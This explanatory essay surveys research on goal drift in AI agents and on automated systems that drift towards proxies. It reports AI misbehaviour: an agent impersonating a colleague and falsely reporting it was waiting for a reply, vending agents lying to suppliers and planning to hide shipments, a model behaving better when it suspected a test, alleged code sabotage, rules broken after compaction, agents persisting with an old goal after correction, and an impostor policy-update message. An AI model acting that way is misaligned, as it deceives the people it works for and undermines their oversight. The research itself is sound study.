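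Agents seem to recover from mistakes more often when they get a signal that something is wrong, but a mistake such as a wrong number in a document produces no error message. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a simulated survival world. Every agent setup that ran out of food eventually found some and ate. Most also recovered from explicit errors, such as trying to build on an invalid site, though often only after many attempts. When no error message prompted them, however, they tended to skip preparations and forget details they had read earlier.

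Agents may also ignore available warnings. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Instead of finding Turner in the company chat, it renamed its account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the larger of their two collections, the first fault typically appeared about a fifth of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually tried again or made a new plan, and no response fully removed the error. The new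 plan often still relied on the false belief that had caused the problem.

These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because the sample excludes runs that succeeded after the agents fixed every mistake. An AI model did the classification, and no person has yet checked a sample of it. But the failures suggest that saving an agent's work and going back to an earlier version is often not enough. Restoring the agent to the point just before its first mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

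## How agents lose hold of the goal they were given

An AI agent can end up working towards something other than what its owner asked for, which researchers call goal drift. The purchasing system that miscounts bolts has not drifted in this way, because its goal is still to count them correctly.

An agent can lose hold of its goal in the middle of a job, without anyone retraining the model. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text, and these stay the same while the agent works. But the goal of a particular job is usually outside the parameters, in a few sentences near the top of a record to which the agent's software adds every message, action and result. The model reads this record before each step to work out what to do next. Its working goal is whatever it takes from the record at that moment, so the goal can change as the record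 grows.

Suppose the manufacturer gives a purchasing agent a 100-word instruction to buy reliable parts at a fair price, and only from approved suppliers. After a few weeks the record contains 100,000 words of quotes, emails and orders, and the instruction is 0.1% of what the model reads. If the last 50 orders all went to the cheapest bidder, the model may continue the pattern. If the manager asked the agent to start by collecting cheaper quotes, it may never move on from that step. When the record gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out the rule about approved suppliers.

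*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a subgoal can displace an agent's original goal. In one example, a search agent finds the actress it needs to answer a question, then runs three more searches on the same film. In a team of agents, a verifier may keep rejecting correct answers because it accepts only those beyond doubt. This drift is hard to spot because each step looks reasonable on its own. The researchers trained a separate agent to watch the work and step in. With about one intervention per task, it raised scores by 6.7 points across seven question-answering tests, compared with 1.8 points for an untrained supervisor.

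### The first measurements

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) made the first systematic measurement of goal drift. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every simulated quarter, it read news and emails, then bought and sold stocks. The messages pushed it towards the other goal without telling it to switch. If its goal was to cut emissions, for example, stakeholders complained about poor returns. Once it switched, news articles praised its new strategy.

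The researchers sorted the stocks into those that suited the agent's goal and those that suited the competing one, and compared how the agent spent its budget with and without the pressure:

> drift score = share spent on suitable stocks without pressure − share spent on them with pressure

An agent that spent 80% of its budget on suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. Scores can range from 0 to 1. Leaving money uninvested also raises the score, so a higher score can reflect indecision as well as a change of goal.

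All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted when the instruction only stated the goal. Over 30 quarters, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to make a profit. The two stronger models drifted most from the profit goal. Drift almost disappeared when the instruction also said that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other completely.

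Some of this drift may have been a sensible reading of a vague instruction. A human fund manager who received many emails from stakeholders about pollution might also conclude that they wanted more than profit.

A harder test used the emphatic instruction throughout. The agent's overall goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund met a target, then switch back and sell its high-emission stocks. The agents drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable stocks in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, it kept only slightly more old ones than it should have. In general, the agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones. A supervisor would probably find a failure to sell harder to notice,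 because it leaves no bad purchase in the log.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agents drifted because the instruction was so far back in the record. They replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance alone explains little of it. Next they restored the original messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of random replies. This is weak evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random text also gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal.

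### Taking over from a weaker agent

In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the stock-trading test with five newer models, running two of them both with and without reasoning (*Inherited Goal Drift*). They gave each agent the profit goal and an even more explicit instruction. GPT-4o mini still drifted, but the newer models held the goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations.

The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, and had it continue the run for 10 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

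In a longer version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary emissions goal for 32 quarters, then for 10 more after it should have switched to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within the next 10 quarters. Most other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

This matters because agents often take over each other's work. A firm may use a cheap model for routine steps and a stronger one for difficult decisions, or upgrade to a new model halfway through a project. If the manufacturer's old purchasing agent has spent six months choosing the cheapest parts, its replacement will read six months of examples of that behavior. The new model might continue the old agent's mistake even if it passed every test that began with a clean record. The firm could give the new agent only the original instruction and the current stock list,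 but the agent would then lack useful history, such as why the old one stopped buying from a certain supplier.

A simple obedience test wouldn't reliably identify the vulnerable models either. Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in the owner's instruction and a contradictory one in a user's message. Qwen3 was among the best at following the owner, while the Gemini models usually followed the user, even though they had resisted drift better than Qwen3 in several other tests. Some apparent drift also came from unclear wording. GPT-5-mini fully recovered from the bad record only when the instruction said explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

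The main result of the takeover test came from a single drifted run, so a different record might have produced more or less inherited drift. In a second simulation, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered much better from a drifted record in this simulation, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may recover better.

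### Rules that disappear from the summary

An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its record. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness regularly replaces older parts of the record with a summary, a process called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how compaction affects rules in the record.

In each test, the agent received a rule, did some unrelated work, and then got a request that would break the rule. For example, a company might forbid emails to outsiders and later ask the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. The seven models never broke a rule while the full record was available. After the record was compacted once, they broke the rule in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5, but zero for GLM-5.1.

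For five of the models, Chen also checked whether the summary had kept the rule. Agents never broke the rule when it was in the summary, but broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. Across all seven models, agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so an agent that loses a rule seems to behave much like one that never had it. Its values haven't changed, and it cannot detect that it is disobeying.

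To test whether the agent or the summary contributed more to rule-breaking, Chen had some models work from summaries written by other models. Each figure below is the share of 15 runs in which the agent broke a rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

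GLM looked safe in the main test because it writes good summaries. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the rule about half the time. The agent also matters, since Claude broke far fewer rules than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

Shorter summaries lose more rules. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Long jobs also need many summaries. If a rule had an independent 88% chance of surviving each one, it would have a 28% chance of surviving ten.

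Rules specific to one organisation are most at risk. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have learned many of the general rules in training, whereas the spending limit exists only in the record. A firm that tests an agent only on obvious dangers could therefore miss violations of its own rules.

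One remedy, which Chen calls pinning, is for the harness to keep a list of rules outside the summary and copy them back in word for word after each compaction. This took only about 47 tokens. In the main test, it brought violations back to zero, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Rules also survived in a protected system message, which some harnesses never summarise. But pinning works only for rules that somebody has written down, so it wouldn't preserve an understanding that the manufacturer looks after its oldest suppliers.

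### Agents that run a business

Business trials test whether agents can keep to a goal for much longer. In an early trial, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first it lost money, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, an agent given $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

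Newer agents do much better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine, and scores the agent on its bank balance after a year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. The best models tended to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models also lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. Because an agent rereads its notes, one dishonest act can become a standing policy. Few owners would want this behavior, but it isn't clear evidence of drift from the assigned goal, since the models were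 told that only the bank balance counted.

The most recent trial used real money. In late November 2026, Andon Labs had three models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results for each business, which give these totals:

| Model | Average loss per business | Sales across five businesses |
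|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

An agent that did nothing would have come first. However, *AutoVend* (2026) points out that many human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours, and that final balances reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. The simulated year is better evidence that today's agents can keep pursuing a simple goal for a long time, though the real businesses show that they can still be bad at achieving it.

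### Drift or a different aim

An agent that starts buying from an unapproved supplier may have drifted, or it may have had a different aim all along and waited for an opportunity. Researchers call it scheming when a model covertly pursues an aim of its own. Correcting the record can fix a drifted agent, but an aim that comes from training would still be there in a fresh copy.

To check for drift, a firm can start a fresh copy of the agent with the original instruction and give it the same opportunity to misbehave. If the copy behaves well and the problem returns only as its record grows, drift is the more likely explanation. Changing one part of the record is even more informative. In one of Chen's tests, GLM broke rules in 60% of runs when the summary left those rules out, and in no runs when Chen put them back.

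The agents in the first stock-trading study moved towards profit or towards lower emissions, depending on which way the messages pushed them. This also suggests that they weren't following an aim of their own, since an agent with its own aim should tend to move the same way regardless of the messages.

An agent with something to hide may also behave better when it thinks someone is watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for the previous version. Drift alone wouldn't explain the drop in Fable 5.2's rate. But the result is tentative, and the sentence may have just made it clearer that the shortcut was unwelcome.

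Asking the agent is less useful. When Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goals at the end of a run, the answers largely matched their behaviour, but a scheming agent could give the right answer without meaning it. Investigators can look for signs of intent instead. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the text the model could read, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how this changed the model's behaviour.

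A dispute from November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that the head of Keeper, an AI matchmaking company, accused Claude of sabotaging its code. By Keeper's account, a manager told Claude to keep all of members' preferences about looks unless they made the results less accurate. But one helper agent set aside ethnicity as a "protected trait", and another added skin tone. A summary for managers left out the change to skin tone, and a month later a different agent applied the rule to a new task.

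Anthropic rejects the accusation of deliberate sabotage. The last step looks like inherited drift, but the first could come from a habit that Claude learned in training. Keeper's evidence is also one-sided, because Keeper asked a rival company's model to look for sabotage and then to summarise the logs. Running fresh copies of Claude on the manager's original instruction would be a better test.

### Holding a goal too firmly

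An agent that never drifts from its goal could also cause problems. Menon and colleagues point out that models currently struggle to stick to a goal, which limits how long they could keep up a deception. They also warn that an agent that holds its goal very firmly may resist people who try to correct it.

In one test, the researchers had an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its original instruction to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did when it could reason first. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3. They may have missed the new instruction, since no later message announced it.

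Qwen3 had also adopted the weaker agent's drift, so it seems to have followed the pattern in the record more than any goal. But GPT-5.1 resisted the pressure, recovered from the bad record and still switched when its instruction changed. An agent can therefore be both steady and correctable, at least in a simple simulation.

An agent doing real work has to know whose corrections to accept. When Chen added a message that falsely claimed to be a policy update from the operator, agents broke pinned rules in 17% of runs. Telling them that nothing in the conversation could override the rules lowered that only to 10%. An agent that ignored all such messages would be safe from impostors, but its real operator couldn't correct it that way either. Chen concludes that operators need a separate, trusted channel for changing an agent's rules, which nobody can imitate by adding text to the conversation.

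## Why a system can drift without being an agent

A credit score has no goals, but a bank that relies on one can still drift far from its original aim. Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and judges its scoring formula by how many borrowers miss a payment in the first six months. Every quarter, its analysts try a few hundred small changes to the formula and keep whichever leads to the fewest missed payments in that period. After some years, the formula may favour people who pay reliably for six months and then stop. It may also refuse people with irregular incomes who would have repaid in full, and who can't show that the bank was wrong because they never got a loan.

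This drift needs a proxy (early defaults), repeated adjustment towards it, and weak correction from the people affected. Without the quarterly adjustments, the bank's formula would stay about as mediocre as it was on the first day. With stronger correction, the drift wouldn't last. If the bank lent to a random 2% of the people it would normally refuse and looked at the results five years later, its analysts would see the problem and could fix it. The formula itself never needs a goal. The analysts steadily push it towards the wrong target, so the drift isn't just a build-up of errors, unlike the damage AI models did to documents they edited.

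### Getting what people can measure

In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argues that something similar could happen to a whole society. He starts from the difference between persuading someone and helping them decide. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method can't be used to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, a police force can easily see whether reported crime has fallen, but can't easily see whether actual crime has fallen.

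Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that can be measured, because it can search a huge number of strategies for those that improve the measurement. It helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure, so Christiano expects AI to strengthen that tendency until improving the measures no longer serves their original purposes. A company that once profited by pleasing customers might profit more by manipulating them. A police force might reduce complaints by discouraging people from complaining.

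People will notice some of this and improve the proxies, and Christiano expects that to work for a while. But as the systems grow more complicated, repairing them becomes a job for AI too, and people have to judge the repairs by something they can measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer.

The argument in the first part of Christiano's essay holds whether or not the AI systems it describes have goals, because the push towards measurable results comes from how people choose and train those systems. Christiano doesn't claim that the systems lack goals, and the essay's second part is about systems that seek influence for themselves.

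The argument's weakest step is the move from saying that proxies are flawed to saying that nobody can repair them. For decades, companies have tuned search engines on measurable behaviour such as clicks, and people can find out far more as a result. The most alarming examples also seem to need more than tuning. Police software that hid a rise in crime from victims, journalists and independent surveys for years would have to anticipate and plan around all of them, which would make it an agent by any ordinary standard. Without agents, the argument better supports a milder outcome, in which institutions do well on what they measure and get worse at everything else.

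### Automated firms that nobody steers

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) examines interactions between firms. In its main story, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions. The software turns out to do almost all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade with each other faster than people can follow, until they form a "production web" that no longer needs outside suppliers. Each company aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible. Because goods are so cheap, nobody can easily prove harm in court, and even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need to survive.

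Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up with the web so they don't lose its business. The ending stays the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning the outcome hardly depends on who carries out which step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one wanders off, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front.

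Competition has the same effect here as the analysts had at the bank, because fast producers grow and slow ones shrink. Critch therefore thinks that making each AI system care about people is not enough, and that societies also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

The strength of that pressure would depend on how much it costs a firm to look after people. Suppose most firms reinvest 99% of their income, while one spends more on human welfare and reinvests 95%. If growth rates are proportional to reinvestment, that firm will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold. It will have grown less but will still be in business. Competition would remove firms like this one only if caring about people were expensive, or if customers abandoned any firm that was slightly slower.

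The story also needs a reason why shareholders keep funding companies whose software will eventually kill them. Competition can trap people in an outcome they all dislike, as it trapped the two bookkeeping firms that stopped reviewing their work. But governments regulate companies over much smaller harms than extinction, so the competitive pressure would have to be unusually strong, or the AI systems would have to be misleading their owners too.

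### What happens when a score leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of drift mathematically. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. A machine changes the world step by step to raise a score that includes some of these attributes but omits at least one.

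"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a machine keeps changing things to raise a score, and this process settles down, every attribute that people value but the score omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the score, so the process wouldn't have finished. The machine doesn't have to plan or understand anything for this to happen, as long as it keeps moving towards higher scores.

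Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a numerical example with two goods. Suppose they are exam results and curiosity, and a school cares equally about both but tunes its lesson-planning software only on exam results. Reaching level x in either takes 2^x units of teaching effort, so each extra level doubles the effort needed. The school has 20 units available and starts at level 3 in both, which uses 16.

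| Stage | Exam level | Curiosity level | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Software uses the spare effort | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Software takes effort from curiosity | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Software takes more | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Exam level can't rise further | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The school's best possible result is about 3.32 levels each in curiosity and exams, for a total of 6.64. The software nearly reaches this by accident, and a school that checked at that stage would be pleased. After that, the software lowers curiosity by three levels while raising exam performance by two-thirds of a level.

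Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large. This requires that pushing any attribute too far eventually becomes impossible or makes things worse overall, and that at least one missing attribute can fall low enough. Neth points out that it may not be able to fall that far. If the school had started at level 2 in both, the total would have risen from 4 to 4.25, so the school would have been better off even with this bad proxy. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

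Neth therefore proposes a different condition: an attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and letting it fall to the minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Under this condition, fully maximising the proxy must leave people worse off. The school that starts at level 3 meets it, because without curiosity its total can't exceed 4.25. Many real institutions probably meet it too, but the result doesn't show how long the decline would take, and real tuning often stops well before the maximum.

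The kind of error in a proxy also matters. Suppose a manufacturer ranks suppliers by a score, and for one supplier in 1,000 a data error makes the score absurdly high. If the firm picks the best of 10 suppliers, there is about a 1% chance that the group includes such an error. If it picks the best of 10,000, it will almost certainly choose a supplier because of an error. Small errors do much less damage, because a supplier with a very high score is still usually a good one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds more generally that when the error produces extreme values more often than the true goal does, selecting harder on the proxy becomes useless and can become harmful.

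People can avoid the decline by updating the score as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if people keep putting the attributes that currently matter most into the score, and if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too much between updates. Correction is therefore weak when the machine changes things faster than people update the score, which is likely when people can't check its work as fast as it is done. Neth objects that people often leave an attribute out because they can't measure it, so they may not know when to put it back. A more modest rule is to stop the machine whenever things seem to be getting worse.

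### Feeds tuned to engagement

Social media feeds are the best-studied real case. In February 2023, Twitter ranked posts partly by predicting whether a user would reply, repost or linger. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each of 806 users with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated both sets without knowing which was which.

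The tweets ranked for engagement expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and they left readers with a lower opinion of that side (0.17). Users didn't prefer the political tweets in this ranking. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more posts they already agreed with. The study shows a gap between engagement and what people want, but not whether that gap grows, because it compared two rankings at one time.

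*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after it ended. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. Their responses to the sleep reminders supplied that information, and the feed began to show them more celebrity content. Nobody at the platform intended this, and the recommender had no goal concerning users' sleep.

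Luo and colleagues also see this as the feed getting better at matching people's tastes. Personalised feeds can help people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than a single bestseller list did, although some gained much more than others.

Much of the selection pressure on a feed comes from the company's choice of which version to release. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest trained its recommender to predict longer-term results, such as deeper sessions and new interests, and deployed the change after experiments showed gains in engagement and retention. Longer-term results are a better proxy than clicks, since people don't often return to something they hate,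 but they still don't measure whether people are glad they returned. The company can change the proxy whenever it likes. Users have less power, although Twitter let them switch to a chronological feed.

### Models trained on other models' output

A model can also drift when its training text comes from an earlier model. Suppose one in 1,000 sentences of human text is about a rare disease. A model learns from that text and writes 1,000 sentences to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, and if so, no later model in the chain will learn about it. Even if some of them do mention it, the mentions can disappear by chance in a later round.

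In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this degradation model collapse, and it was much milder when they kept 10% of the original text in every round.

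In another 2024 paper, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that this result, which many people took to mean that AI text would ruin future models, depends on throwing the old data away. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If the new data is added to the old, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its value in the first generation. Developers now deliberately train on large amounts of AI-written text, and their models have kept improving, partly because developers can discard AI-written solutions that fail a test.

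The pressure in model collapse comes from the training procedure, which rewards a model for matching its training text, whether people or other models wrote it. The developer can correct the drift by keeping human-written text in the training data and testing the model on rare topics. Patients with a rare disease can't do much about the drift, and they may never learn why the model lacks information about their disease.

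Filtering the data prevents this kind of collapse but brings back the problem of proxies, because somebody has to decide which outputs to keep. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI could correct the drift quickly because flattery is easy to see and many users complained.

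### The flash crash

The flash crash of 2010 happened much faster. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It used volume as a proxy for how many contracts the market could absorb.

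High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon began to recover.

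No program had the goal of crashing the market. The longer-term pressure came from trading firms, which keep algorithms that make money in ordinary conditions. Those results rarely include a crash lasting minutes. The investor could have avoided contributing to the crash by setting a minimum price for its sell order, and the exchange could stop the trading because it had prepared for such an event. Ordinary shareholders could do nothing in time. How much the sell order mattered is still disputed, and US authorities later blamed the crash partly on fake orders by a London trader, Navinder Sarao. If they were right, a person helped start the crash, but the programs still spread it.

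### Has the agency only moved?

A critic could reply that these cases involved an agent all along. A company that tests hundreds of rankings and releases the ones that hold people's attention is pursuing attention, even if the ranking software isn't. One could say the same of a market or a training process, since each produces more of whatever it rewards.

Whether to call a drifting system an agent is partly a dispute about words, but an agent would also behave differently when someone tried to correct it. If one way to reach its goal were blocked, it would look for another.

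| Case | What does the selecting | What would happen if someone changed the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement feed | Managers and engineers who choose between versions | The software would follow the new measure, but the company might fight the change if it lost revenue |
| Model collapse | The training procedure and the choice of data | The next model would follow the new data, with no resistance |
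| Flash crash | Trading firms that keep profitable algorithms | The programs would stop feeding each other, but the firms would look for new ways to profit |

The critic is right about feeds, where the company is an agent. This is partly good news, because a government can fine a company or negotiate with it. The objection is weaker for model collapse, where nothing would try to get around a correction. Markets are somewhere in between, because they contain many agents but no firm was aiming for the crash. Critch accepts that one could define "agent" broadly enough to include such processes, but thinks the confusion would outweigh the benefit.

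In all three cases, the system can drift without having a goal. A regulator who proved that a feed's ranking model had no goals would therefore learn very little about whether the feed would drift.

Whether a system is an agent still affects how bad the drift can get. A ranking model can only choose among existing posts, whereas an agent with the same target could write posts, message users or hide complaints. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable agent causes catastrophe by pursuing a fixed goal defined only by outcomes, even though random or simple behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results.

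### Could AI do without agents?

Some researchers would avoid building general-purpose agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that very advanced AI could consist of many separate services. To build a bridge, for example, one service might suggest designs, another test them against floods and a third estimate their cost, while people choose between the results. Some services could act as agents, but only on limited tasks with limited time and resources. Drexler argued that such services could even automate AI research, so nobody would need a single system with broad goals.

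In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be trained to understand the world instead of acting in it or pleasing people. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of possible answers to questions. The system could help scientists, or act as a guardrail for AI agents by blocking proposed actions it estimated were too likely to cause harm.

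Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already set out the main objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Having a person approve and carry out each suggestion is slow and expensive, so users will want the system to act for itself. Agents may also become more capable, because they can choose what to read, which experiment to run and how to use their computing time.

Turning a tool into an agent can take very little work. A programmer can take a model that only answers questions and write a short loop that prompts it for the best next step towards a goal, carries out that step, adds the result to the record and repeats. The model still only returns text, but the whole system is now an agent. It may be a poor one if the model never learned to plan over many steps, so the model's design still matters.

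As Gwern predicted, programmers have moved from tools that completed a line of code to agents that work for hours. The change has been slower elsewhere, and few small businesses use agents yet. Law and liability can also keep people in charge of decisions where mistakes are dangerous, even if an agent would be faster.

Non-agentic designs would remove some of the most serious dangers if they worked and people didn't turn them into agents by running them in loops. A system with no aims of its own has none to hide and no reason to resist being switched off. Limited services would also be easier to test and replace than one agent that runs a whole department.

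A guardrail would be less useful against harm that builds up slowly. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm. A company that takes 10,000 actions, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance, would never trigger it but would cause serious harm twice on average. The guardrail could catch this if it also added up the risk across actions. But somebody would still have to define harm, and a definition that covers only measurable harm is another proxy.

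These designs also wouldn't change what companies select for. A platform could use even a perfectly honest Scientist AI to predict which post is most likely to keep each user watching. If the platform showed those posts, it would still be running an engagement feed, but with more accurate predictions.

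## Why the handover is hard to reverse

When the manufacturer finds that its purchasing system has been picking bad suppliers, it can correct the system, replace it or give the work back to people. Even a firm that never wants to give the work back benefits from employing people who could do it, because they are usually the ones who can tell whether a correction has worked. Firms can lose this ability in several ways, some of which take much longer to undo than others.

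### Skills that fade

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the large bowel). Doctors used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The study measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

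The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in every 17. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, the clinics also changed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest beforehand, as we would expect if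 those high rates had been partly luck.

Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before it was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. If the drop is real, either the AI didn't make up for any skill the doctors had lost, or something else lowered the rate both with and without the AI.

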